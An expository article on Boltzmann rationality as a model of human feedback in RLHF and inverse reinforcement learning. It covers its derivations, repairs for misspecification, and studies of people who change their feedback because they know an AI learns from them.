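# Boltzmann rationality as a model of human feedback, and people who know a machine is learning from them

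## What Boltzmann rationality assumes about people and how a machine learns with it

Boltzmann rationality is a mathematical model of human choice. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. Engineers use it in systems that infer what people want from what they do, such as robots that learn from demonstrations and chatbots that improve through users' ratings. These systems have only behaviour as evidence, so they need an assumption about how people's wants affect it, and Boltzmann rationality is the usual choice. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

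The assumption can fail when people know that a system is learning from them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a tax form and gets a correct answer with a good joke in it. She laughs but clicks thumbs-down, because she believes the chatbot will learn from the click and she doesn't want a joke in every answer from now on. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes the same behaviour on Instagram, where a user interested in a video hides that interest to avoid a feed full of similar ones. What the user does depends on what she thinks the algorithm records. She might cut a cat video short if she thinks it records viewing time, but watch to the end and withhold the like if she thinks it records only likes.

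A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will usually read that thumbs-down as a sign that the woman disliked the answer. Her knowledge that a system learns from her, together with her beliefs about what it knows and what it will do with her feedback, is her *awareness of the learner*. ("Situational awareness", in writing on AI safety, usually describes an AI that knows it is in training; here the one who knows is the human.)

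### From rewards to choices

A *reward function*, r, gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is, in this case for the person. The *choice set*, C, contains the options the person had. The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better one. On the other side sits the *learner*, the system that sees the choice and tries to infer r, and the learner's assumption about how r turns into choices is its *human model*. Under Boltzmann rationality the probability of choosing option c grows exponentially with its reward:

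P(c) ∝ exp(β·r(c))

To get an actual probability, divide exp(β·r(c)) by the sum of the same expression over every option in C.

With only two options, a and b, the fraction simplifies to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the logistic curve, and statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If the options have rewards of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99.3% at β = 5. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages.

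Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping chatbots, relies on this curve. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward function, usually a neural network, that makes people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train a *policy*, the rule the chatbot uses to pick its answers, to score well on the fitted function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Boltzmann model as the most widely used account of human feedback in RLHF and notes that the common form sets β to 1. One influential system from 2017 also allowed for error in a cruder way, by assuming that people follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise.

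In tasks where one action leads to others, such as driving, the immediate reward is a poor guide because an action with little reward now may lead to more later. The usual fix is to replace r(c) with the action's Q-value, the total reward that follows if the person takes the action and behaves optimally from then on. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines Boltzmann rationality in this way and distinguishes it from causal entropy maximisation, a closely related model that suits a person who avoids plans that a small slip would ruin. Q-values account for the later effects of the person's action within the task, but not for its effect on what a machine learns from it.

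### From choices back to rewards

To learn, the system runs the formula backwards. It starts with a prior, P(r), which states how plausible each candidate reward function is before any feedback arrives. After seeing choice c it applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

Reward functions that made the observed choice likely gain weight and the others lose it.

Suppose the learner is considering two candidate descriptions of what the chatbot user values. In the first, a jokey answer is worth 2 to her and a plain answer 1. In the second, the numbers are swapped. The learner starts by giving each candidate a probability of 50%. If she picks the jokey answer and the learner assumes β = 1, the probability of the first candidate rises to 73%. Three such choices bring it to 95%. A learner that assumes β = 5 reaches 99.3% after one choice, and one that assumes β = 0 learns nothing from any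 number of choices, because it treats them as random. So β also sets how strongly each piece of feedback changes the learner's estimate. For the woman who clicked thumbs-down on a joke she liked, assuming she is more reliable makes the learner settle on the wrong candidate faster.

Choices leave something undetermined even when the model is right. Rearranging the two-option formula gives

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β·(r(a) − r(b))

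The learner can estimate only the left side by watching, and on the right β and the reward difference appear only as a product. Someone who picks a over b 73% of the time may have β = 1 and a reward difference of 1. She may also have β = 5 and a difference of 0.2 (a careful person who barely cares which she gets), or β = 0.1 and a difference of 10 (a careless person with a great deal at stake). No number of comparisons between a and b can distinguish these cases. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of fixing the temperature, 1/β, at 1 and measuring all rewards in the resulting units. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β itself requires a calibration task in which the reward is already known.

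Not knowing the scale of the rewards does little harm when a learner serves one person and only has to pick her best option, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change their order. It matters more when a system combines feedback from many people, or several kinds of feedback, each with its own reliability.

### Where the formula came from

Psychologists and economists used the formula long before machine learning researchers did. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. The Boltzmann formula has this property. Adding a third answer with reward 0 to the pair above, at β = 1, changes the shares to 67%, 24% and 9%, but the odds between the first two remain about 2.7 to 1.

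The converse also holds, and Pitis gives the argument. Suppose the odds of a over b depend only on the difference in their values, through some increasing function ψ. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. So ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) for any two differences, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. Luce meant his axiom to describe human choice, but Pitis uses it as a rule for how an artificial agent ought to choose, so the derivation is not evidence about people.

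The argument also needs at least three options. With two, any increasing curve satisfies Luce's axiom, so the axiom gives no special reason to use the logistic curve in RLHF when the data consist only of pairs. The axiom is also implausible when options resemble each other. Suppose a user likes a jokey answer and a plain one equally and picks each half the time. If a near-copy of the plain answer is added, the formula predicts that the user will pick the jokey one only a third of the time, even though the user's taste hasn't changed.

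Economists derived the same mathematics from different assumptions, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces both their work and the machine-learning work. In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes. She sees things that the researcher cannot, and these add a random shock to the value of each option. She then picks the option with the highest total value. If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution), her choices look to the researcher exactly like Boltzmann choices. The "noise" in the formula can therefore represent either the person's errors or the researcher's ignorance, and the choice data alone may not reveal which.

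Machine learning used Boltzmann rationality in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse method in 2000. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues gave it a maximum-entropy form, which chooses the most spread-out probability distribution over behaviour that matches certain features of the observed data. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Such data suit the Boltzmann assumption well, because a driver going to work presumably picks a road to get there, without thinking about what a machine might learn from the choice.

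Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a maximum-entropy argument aimed at feedback in particular. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for good enough. Say that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε, and that the learner knows nothing else about how she chooses. Which distribution over her choices should it assume? Any distribution narrower than necessary would smuggle in knowledge that the learner lacks, so it should take the one with the highest entropy, a measure of spread, that still has the required average. Writing p(c) for the probability of option c, the problem is

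maximise −Σ p(c)·ln p(c), subject to Σ p(c)·r(c) = max r − ε

The solution is p(c) ∝ exp(β·r(c)), where β is the value that gives the required average. With rewards of 2 and 1, a person who falls short of the better reward by 0.27 on average has β = 1, and one who falls short by 0.007 has β = 5. At a shortfall of 0.5, the person does no better than choosing at random, and β is 0. At larger shortfalls β is negative, which describes someone who prefers the worse option.

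This argument is a better defence of the formula than convenience, though convenience matters a lot in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues list the simple closed form, which makes the model easy to fit, among the main reasons for its popularity. But the Boltzmann distribution is the least committal choice only if the learner's sole information is how well the person does on r. If the learner also knows that she is choosing with its future behaviour in mind, the same principle would lead to a different distribution.

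### Reading a push or an off-switch as a choice

Thumbs and comparisons are plainly choices, while a shove to a robot's arm is less obviously one. The main contribution of Jeon and colleagues is a scheme, *reward-rational choice*, that treats them all alike. The designer first specifies what options the person had, including options nobody listed for her. The designer then specifies what robot behaviour each option stands for, since the reward function can score only behaviour, not a shove or a sentence. Jeon and colleagues call this second step *grounding*. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before.

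| Feedback | Options the person chose among | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Each stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | Each stands for itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still; or the path the robot was about to complete |
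| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did; or what the person had expected it to do |

When a person switches a machine off, the learner can treat this as a choice to stop it rather than do nothing and let it carry on. It can then conclude that whatever it was about to do had low reward. The learner can apply the same method to evidence that nobody meant as feedback. If a carpet is untrodden but the path beside it is worn, people have evidently been choosing to walk around the carpet.

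Some kinds of feedback rule out more possibilities about what a person wants than others. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot can learn about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration also shows that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have walked elsewhere. When the learner was allowed to choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were most informative early on, and comparisons became so later, for fine-tuning. But a demonstration doesn't list the alternatives, so the learner has to guess what they were, and it can guess wrong.

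To combine several pieces of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities, each calculated with its own β. This treats the pieces as independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues noticed that this assumption fails when a person can choose among several feedback channels, because the choice of channel is also informative. They call this choice *meta-choice* and model it with a second Boltzmann formula. In one simulation, a robot heads for a goal near lava, and the person can either correct its path or turn it off. If every available correction runs through the lava and the person turns the robot off, a learner that knows she could have corrected it can be more confident that lava is bad. If a safe correction exists and she makes it instead of turning the robot off, the learner can infer that reaching the goal matters to her. Learners that took the choice of channel into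 account made better decisions afterwards if the simulated person chose the channel with care, but the extra inference did harm if she chose at random.

Meta-choice brings the scheme closest to modelling a person who knows the robot is learning from her, since she can only choose between feedback channels that she knows the robot can interpret. But the formula still scores each channel by the robot behaviour it stands for, not by what the robot will believe afterwards.

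Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) later put the scheme to practical use in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, in ten simulated environments, and found that several could compete with the usual comparisons. Software generated the feedback from a known reward and could add noise. This is a fair test of how a learner handles error, but it cannot show how a learner handles feedback from people who know it is learning from them, because the simulated annotators don't take into account what the learner will do next.

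### What the reward term leaves out

In every version so far, r(c) scores the option c, or the behaviour it stands for. It has no term for what the learner will conclude from c or do differently as a result. Dragan's lecture slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, show the Boltzmann formula with the remark that it is "missing the future robot actions". The slides then cover games in which each party's payoff depends on what the other does, with cars on a road as the example.

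Dragan (2017) argues in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that people may act roughly optimally for their reward function until they know that a robot is trying to learn from them, and then they start to teach. A gymnastics coach, for example, shows a move to a pupil differently from how she would perform it at the Olympics. In Dragan's worked example, a map has two equally good spots. An expert walks to the nearer one, so a robot watching her has trouble inferring that the other is also good. A teacher visits both, which is less efficient but shows the robot that both are good.

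A *literal human* does the task well, as if nobody were learning from her. A *pedagogic human* chooses actions or feedback to teach the learner, even if that means doing the task less well. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is fine, the literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while the pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. The paper models the pedagogic human by adding a term to the reward at each step. This term is the increase in the probability that a literal-minded robot assigns to her true reward function, multiplied by a weight κ that represents how much she cares about teaching.

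A third term, *strategic human*, describes someone who chooses feedback for its effect on the learner's later behaviour, whether or not it reports their preferences truthfully. The woman who marked down the joke is an example, because she isn't teaching the chatbot what she thought of its answer. A pedagogic human can arise as a special case. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the person wants to do well together with the robot, and she teaches it only because a robot that understands her is more help.

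One formula can cover all these people. The following is an extension of the Boltzmann model put together here from the ideas above, and none of the works named so far states it in this form:

P(c) ∝ exp(β·[r(c) + κ·V(c)])

V(c) is the value, by the person's own standards, that she expects from the learner's later behaviour if she gives feedback c. It depends on her beliefs about the learner, which may be wrong. The weight κ sets how much this value counts for her relative to the immediate choice. Milli and Dragan's κ multiplies a gain in the learner's accuracy, whereas this κ multiplies the value of what the learner does. A person who cares about the learner's accuracy never wants to mislead it, but one who cares about its later behaviour may want to if she thinks it will overreact to an honest answer. When κ = 0, the model reduces to the literal human.

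In the joke example, thumbs-up stands for the jokey answer, worth 2 to her, and thumbs-down for the plain one she had expected, worth 1. She thinks a thumbs-up will lead to a run of jokes that she values at 0 in total, and a thumbs-down to a run of plain answers that she values at 3. With κ = 1, the totals are 2 for thumbs-up and 4 for thumbs-down. She clicks thumbs-down 88% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 5.

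So she is still Boltzmann-rational. She picks the option with the higher total more often, and more reliably as β rises, but the learner is wrong about the quantity she is maximising. A wrong β or a systematic bias causes other errors, but changing β will not fix this one. With her true rewards of 2 and 1 and no κ term, she would not choose thumbs-down more than half the time at any β of zero or above. A learner that observes her clicking it repeatedly, and rules out negative β, has to infer that she prefers plain answers to this one.

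On the economists' reading, the simple formula requires the shocks the observer cannot see to be independent from one option and one occasion to the next. Her concern for the future is also hidden from the observer, but a wish to avoid a feed full of jokes affects her choice in the same way every time a joke appears, so it does not average out with more data. Including that concern in r would give the right choice probabilities. But r is meant to show which answers to give, and it could no longer do so if it mixed how good the answer was with what she expected the learner to infer from her click. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person and the robot as two players who share a reward that only the person knows.

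How much this matters depends on how much V differs between the options. The difference is close to zero for a driver who doesn't think about the map, and for anyone who believes that one click among millions changes nothing. It can be large for someone whose own assistant adapts to her from day to day.

Where it is large, the earlier problem of scale gets worse. Choices between a and b now determine only β·[(r(a) − r(b)) + κ·(V(a) − V(b))]. A user who dislikes jokes and a user who fears getting too many of them can click identically. As the Instagram case shows, two users who value a video equally may also behave differently because one thinks the app counts seconds and the other thinks it counts likes. To recover r from such data, the learner needs evidence about what each person believes it will do with their feedback.

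## What a wrong model of people costs, and repairs that ignore the learner

A learner can also misread people who don't know that anything is learning from them. People have habits, blind spots and bad days, but the Boltzmann formula allows only for random slips that get rarer as more is at stake. Researchers call a mismatch between the human model a learner assumes and the way people really behave *misspecification*. The woman who marks down a joke she liked causes one kind of misspecification, and a commuter with a favourite road or a novice who can't yet steer causes another. There are remedies for ordinary mismatches like the commuter's and the novice's, but they do little to correct the one the woman causes.

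### Routes that look alike

The near-copy problem from the chatbot example also affects routes. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. If a second path on the right differs from the first by only a few steps, the predicted chance of going right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Adjusting β doesn't help, because exp(β·r) is the same for every path and cancels out.

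When the options are a few chatbot answers, a designer can spot a near-copy and delete it. This doesn't work for paths of movement, because there are endlessly many others between any two. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that these paths are also unevenly spread. A path through open space has many more similar paths around it than one that squeezes between two obstacles. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts that people will tend to choose paths from regions where there are many similar ones, regardless of what they want.

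Their repair divides each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(x) ∝ exp(r(x)) / Σ s(x, y)

Here x is a path, the sum runs over every available path y (including x itself), and s(x, y) is the similarity of the two. If s is 1 for near-copies and 0 otherwise, the two right-hand paths have their weights halved, so the left path again gets a probability of 1/2 and the right-hand paths get 1/4 each. In practice, s decreases smoothly as two paths differ more in their features, such as length or distance from an obstacle. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

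Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 77 people recruited online. One group saw a small map with a left path and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% of them went left. A second group of 37 saw the same map with two more paths on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. The sample was too small to show that LESS is exactly right, and neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths. But chance would not easily explain an error as large as the Boltzmann model's.

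Crowding also distorts what a learner infers. If a person demonstrates a path with many near-copies, a Boltzmann learner treats her choice as weak evidence, because many other paths would have served her just as well, while it treats the choice of a path with few neighbours as strong evidence. In simulations, LESS recovered the reward function better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated people followed LESS, and worse when they followed the Boltzmann formula, so its benefit depends on which formula real people resemble more.

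In a further experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep it away from a laptop. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. With one demonstration of the laptop task and samples of up to 100 paths, the learner's conclusions varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under the Boltzmann model. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the conclusions varied less under the Boltzmann model. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment could measure how consistent the conclusions were but not whether they were correct.

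### Overrating people's reliability

LESS does not specify a value for β, which many systems set to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

The chatbot example, with one candidate reward function favouring jokey answers and the other plain ones, shows why. A user who never thinks about the learner and picks the better answer 73% of the time has a true β of 1. Over three choices, she has about an 18% chance of picking the worse answer at least twice. If she picks it exactly twice, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives the wrong candidate a probability of 73%, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 99.3%.

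Assuming too low a β mostly slows learning, but the learner still moves in the right direction. If a user always picks the better answer, a learner that assumes β = 0.1 needs 30 choices to reach 95% confidence in the right candidate, while one that assumes β = 1 needs three.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of the first point. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by g, the learner assigns that choice a probability of at most exp(−β·g) under her true reward function. This limit shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. For g = 1, it is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that assumes a high β therefore treats her mistake as strong evidence that she has a different reward function.

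They also argue that a low β is harmless when the person never errs, because her true reward function still fits her choices best. This claim is too strong, because their proof leaves out the formula's denominator. With it included, a reward function that exaggerates the gap between her choice and the alternatives fits better than the true one. That function still ranks her choice first, though, which is enough for a learner that only has to find her favourite.

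Ghosal and colleagues simulated people on small grid maps where each square's colour determined its reward. They first fitted β in a calibration phase with a known reward function, then had the learner infer an unknown one. For very noisy people, the learner did much better with the fitted β than with the default of 1, and about as well as with the true β.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors. It improved results for simulated people who undervalued later rewards and for those who judged an experience by its most intense moment. It made no difference for optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A learner given an exact model of the bias often did far better than one given only a well-chosen β.

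The right β also changes which questions a learner should ask. Jeon and colleagues had found demonstrations most informative at the start of learning, but Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when the person is unreliable. Someone who demonstrates almost at random can produce any path, and most paths reveal little. With a comparison, the learner can choose two options that are worth asking about.

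Their study with real people had only seven participants, who gave demonstrations using controls made deliberately hard to use and comparisons through an easy interface. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from comparisons, where people made few mistakes. It helped most when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request. The method requires people to pursue an assigned goal during calibration, and they may be more or less careful with that goal than with their own.

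One β for each kind of feedback still treats every comparison as equally trustworthy. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each comparison. Their leading example is the Linda problem, a classic of psychology. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In their method, a language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the answer a person chose reflects a bias of this sort. The learner then uses

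β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

At D = θ, β is one half. It falls towards 0 as the judge grows more suspicious, and k sets how sharply.

Suppose three out of four people prefer the biased answer to some question. If the learner assumes the same positive β for everyone, the biased answer gets the higher reward, whatever that β is. With a separate β for each group, the correct answer gets the higher reward once the minority's β is more than three times the majority's.

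Horter and colleagues built such data from questions with known answers, by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a language model on it. The model answered 42.4% of 2,900 test questions correctly before this training, 67.6% after training with the varying β, and about 2% after training with a fixed β of 1. The gain over the fixed β depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. It was more than 80 percentage points where the judge recognised the bias more than 85% of the time, and at most one point where the judge did little better than chance.

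No real annotators took part, and every question had a right answer that the judge might recognise. But whether a joke belongs in a reply about tax is a matter of taste. If the judge found the woman's thumbs-down suspicious, the learner would lower β and largely ignore it, even though it contains information about how she wants the chatbot to behave.

### Habits and beginners

Lowering β treats human errors as noise that averages out over time, but many do not average out. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a woman who walks to work. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days in a row. If the learner is certain that she wants the shortest walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

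Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to her whole policy, across all situations, instead of to each choice:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

J(π) is the total reward she can expect from following policy π. Good policies start out more probable than bad ones, and the learner updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it watches her. Suppose she could only have one of two habits, always A or always B. The A habit would start out less likely, but a single morning on route A would rule out the B habit. The real model also includes people who vary their route, so the learner needs to watch her for a few more mornings.

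There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn a string of random numbers into a policy, with each string standing for one possible person. They trained it to produce policies that earn a high reward and differ from each other. This step used only the rules of the task and its reward function, and no human data.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model had to predict a player's next action during rounds of about three minutes. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens. Most of the players' actions were standing still, which accounted for part of the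 Boltzmann model's failure. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, it predicted better, but still less well than the other two models.

Software partners trained with the policy distribution also cooperated better with a simulated human than partners trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving them a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the method is meant to learn a person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference as well, but they knew the reward function in all their experiments and did not test this. A model that predicts behavior better can still be worse at inferring rewards.

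If a user always marks down jokes, even ones she enjoys, a learner using the Boltzmann policy distribution could learn to predict her next click. But if it assumed that she should approve of whatever she enjoys, it would treat her habit as a persistent mistake.

A beginner's errors, by contrast, fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system can infer from someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The answer depends on how she learns. The paper offers proofs but no experiments.

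They first assume only that her choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking her favourite. The system can then find the favourite by guessing, at each step, that her last choice is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than her own loss from experimenting. But the system can't learn how she ranks the rest. If she picks thrillers every time, she may find everything else worthless, or she may like all genres equally and never bother to switch. The system can't tell which is true, however long it watches, because her choices are the same in both cases.

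They then assume that she follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of her own tastes that gradually approach the truth. The system can count how often she picks each genre and convert the shares back into rewards. If her own estimates improve quickly enough, the system's total error over T choices grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average error per choice shrinks towards zero. The system has to know β, and she has to keep picking her less favoured genres now and then, because those choices show how she ranks them.

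### How much a small mismatch can matter

All of these models are still wrong in some way. Improving them bit by bit is worthwhile if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward function, but if it can cause a large one, a good model may be no safer than a poor one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove results supporting each possibility in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

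The negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a wheel. For any assumed human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but about whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

A made-up driver illustrates how the proof works. She turns the wheel by exactly 20 degrees. Under the assumed model, this suggests that she likes the scenic road. In fact she has a quirk of favouring that exact angle, which she would have only if she preferred the motorway. The quirk covers such a narrow range of angles that it barely affects her driving overall, but the learner's one observation falls within that range, so the learner infers the wrong preference. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since the quirk has to coincide with the data.

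Their good news is a bound that holds on average over the data a person might produce:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c is larger when behaviour indicates the reward more sharply. If the bound holds, halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

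The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. People who think about the learner can violate it too. For example, an Instagram user might be more likely to like a video the more she enjoys it, but only up to a point, beyond which she holds back because she fears a feed full of similar videos.

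Hong and colleagues also tested their optimistic conclusion on ten people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was from how people flew. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed human model step by step from a nearly perfect pilot to an imitation of the real players, the error in the inferred position fell. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's horizontal position, and a chatbot has to learn much more than that about its users.

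Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test. They give the learner unlimited data and ask when the reward function it infers is exactly right for practical purposes. A Boltzmann learner will identify the best policy if, in every situation, the real person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often. It will rank all policies correctly only if the person also follows the Boltzmann formula and the learner is wrong about nothing except β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same result for causal entropy maximisation, which tolerates an error only in the assumed amount of randomness. The woman who marks down good jokes fails even the easier condition, because she most often picks the option with the lower reward.

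A learner also has to model people's patience correctly. The usual way to express patience is a discount rate γ, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as one now. Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. If her γ is 0.7, the later reward is worth only 0.69 to her, so she takes the 1. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 would calculate that the later reward is worth 1.46 to her and predict that she will wait. When she doesn't, it underestimates how much she cares about the later reward.

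Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policy when the learner has the wrong discount factor γ or is wrong about what actions lead to. They found the result about γ surprising because designers often choose γ rather arbitrarily. They expected that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct policies, but their method could only distinguish exact matches from mismatches.

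Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Their measure of distance between two reward functions is zero only if both rank all policies alike. They object that the squared distance used by Hong and colleagues does not track whether the rankings agree. If jokes are worth 0.01 more than plain answers in one reward function and 0.01 less in another, the two functions are close in squared distance but lead to opposite behaviour. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

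These objections weaken the bound more than they weaken the experiments. In the cases Hong and colleagues tried, common biases such as impatience did gradual harm, and better human models helped. But there is no general guarantee that improving the human model will improve the inferred reward function.

### Separating what people want from how they err

If a learner doesn't assume people's errors in advance, it needs more than their behaviour to work those errors out, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner can't recover both the reward function and the human model from a single set of data, even if it prefers the simplest combination of the two.

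In the Boltzmann formula, choice probabilities depend only on the product β·r, so β = 1 with rewards of 2 and 1 gives the same behaviour as β = −1 with rewards of −2 and −1. The person could therefore be someone who usually gets what she wants, or someone who wants the opposite and usually fails to get it. She could also be an automaton who wants nothing and acts by rote. All three descriptions predict her actions equally well, so more data of the same kind will never show which is right.

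A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Suppose the learner measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the sensible person into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, so the two descriptions are almost equally simple. The automaton is a bigger problem because it is always close to the simplest description available. Any full description of a person's wants and errors must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates only the behaviour. The automaton is that program with a note that she wants nothing. The true description, which includes real human values and biases, may well be longer.

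Most people would immediately reject the perverse person and the automaton because of what they already know about people. A learner needs some such knowledge from outside the data. One example is the assumption that β is positive. Another is the calibration phase that Ghosal and colleagues used, in which the learner knows what a person is trying to achieve and can therefore see her errors.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed learning people's biases from demonstrations across several similar tasks, where the goals may change while a bias stays the same. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Horter and colleagues add that attempts to learn how people decide have often worked better with known biases built in. Extra tasks also can't rule out that a person always wants the opposite of what she pursues, because that explanation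 fits her behavior in every task.

Suppose the chatbot's maker now tells the woman with the tax question that her clicks no longer train anything. With β = 1, as in the earlier example, her chance of giving the joke a thumbs-up would rise from 12% to 73%, even though her taste, options and reliability have not changed. None of LESS, a fitted β, a learned habit or a model of a beginner would predict this change, because each describes someone who may choose badly but never considers what the learner will do with her choice.

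## People who know an AI is learning from them: an ultimatum game and a music player

To test whether people behave differently when they know a system is learning from them, researchers give two groups the same task and tell only one group about the learning. If people's choices depend only on the task, as the Boltzmann formula assumes, both groups should choose alike. In a bargaining game, people who knew about the learning turned down money that others took. In another experiment, people who expected a music player to recommend songs to them afterwards pressed more buttons and spent less time on each song.

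### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money between two players, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Psychologists therefore use the game to measure how much money people will give up for fairness.

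Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people play the responder online. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session within a few weeks. The 103 people in the control group heard nothing about training. Everyone saw 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half labeled as coming from an AI and half as coming from a human. In each round, the first group also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train the AI.

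The researchers counted offers of up to $3 as unfair. The trainers rejected more of these than the control group did (t(196) = 2.62, p = 0.01), but the groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 to $6 (t(200) = −0.55, p = 0.58). Here p is the probability of a gap at least this large if training made no difference. A direct test also found that the effect of training depended on the fairness of the offer (F(1, 211) = 8.97, p = 0.003). The gap on unfair offers works out to a little over a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

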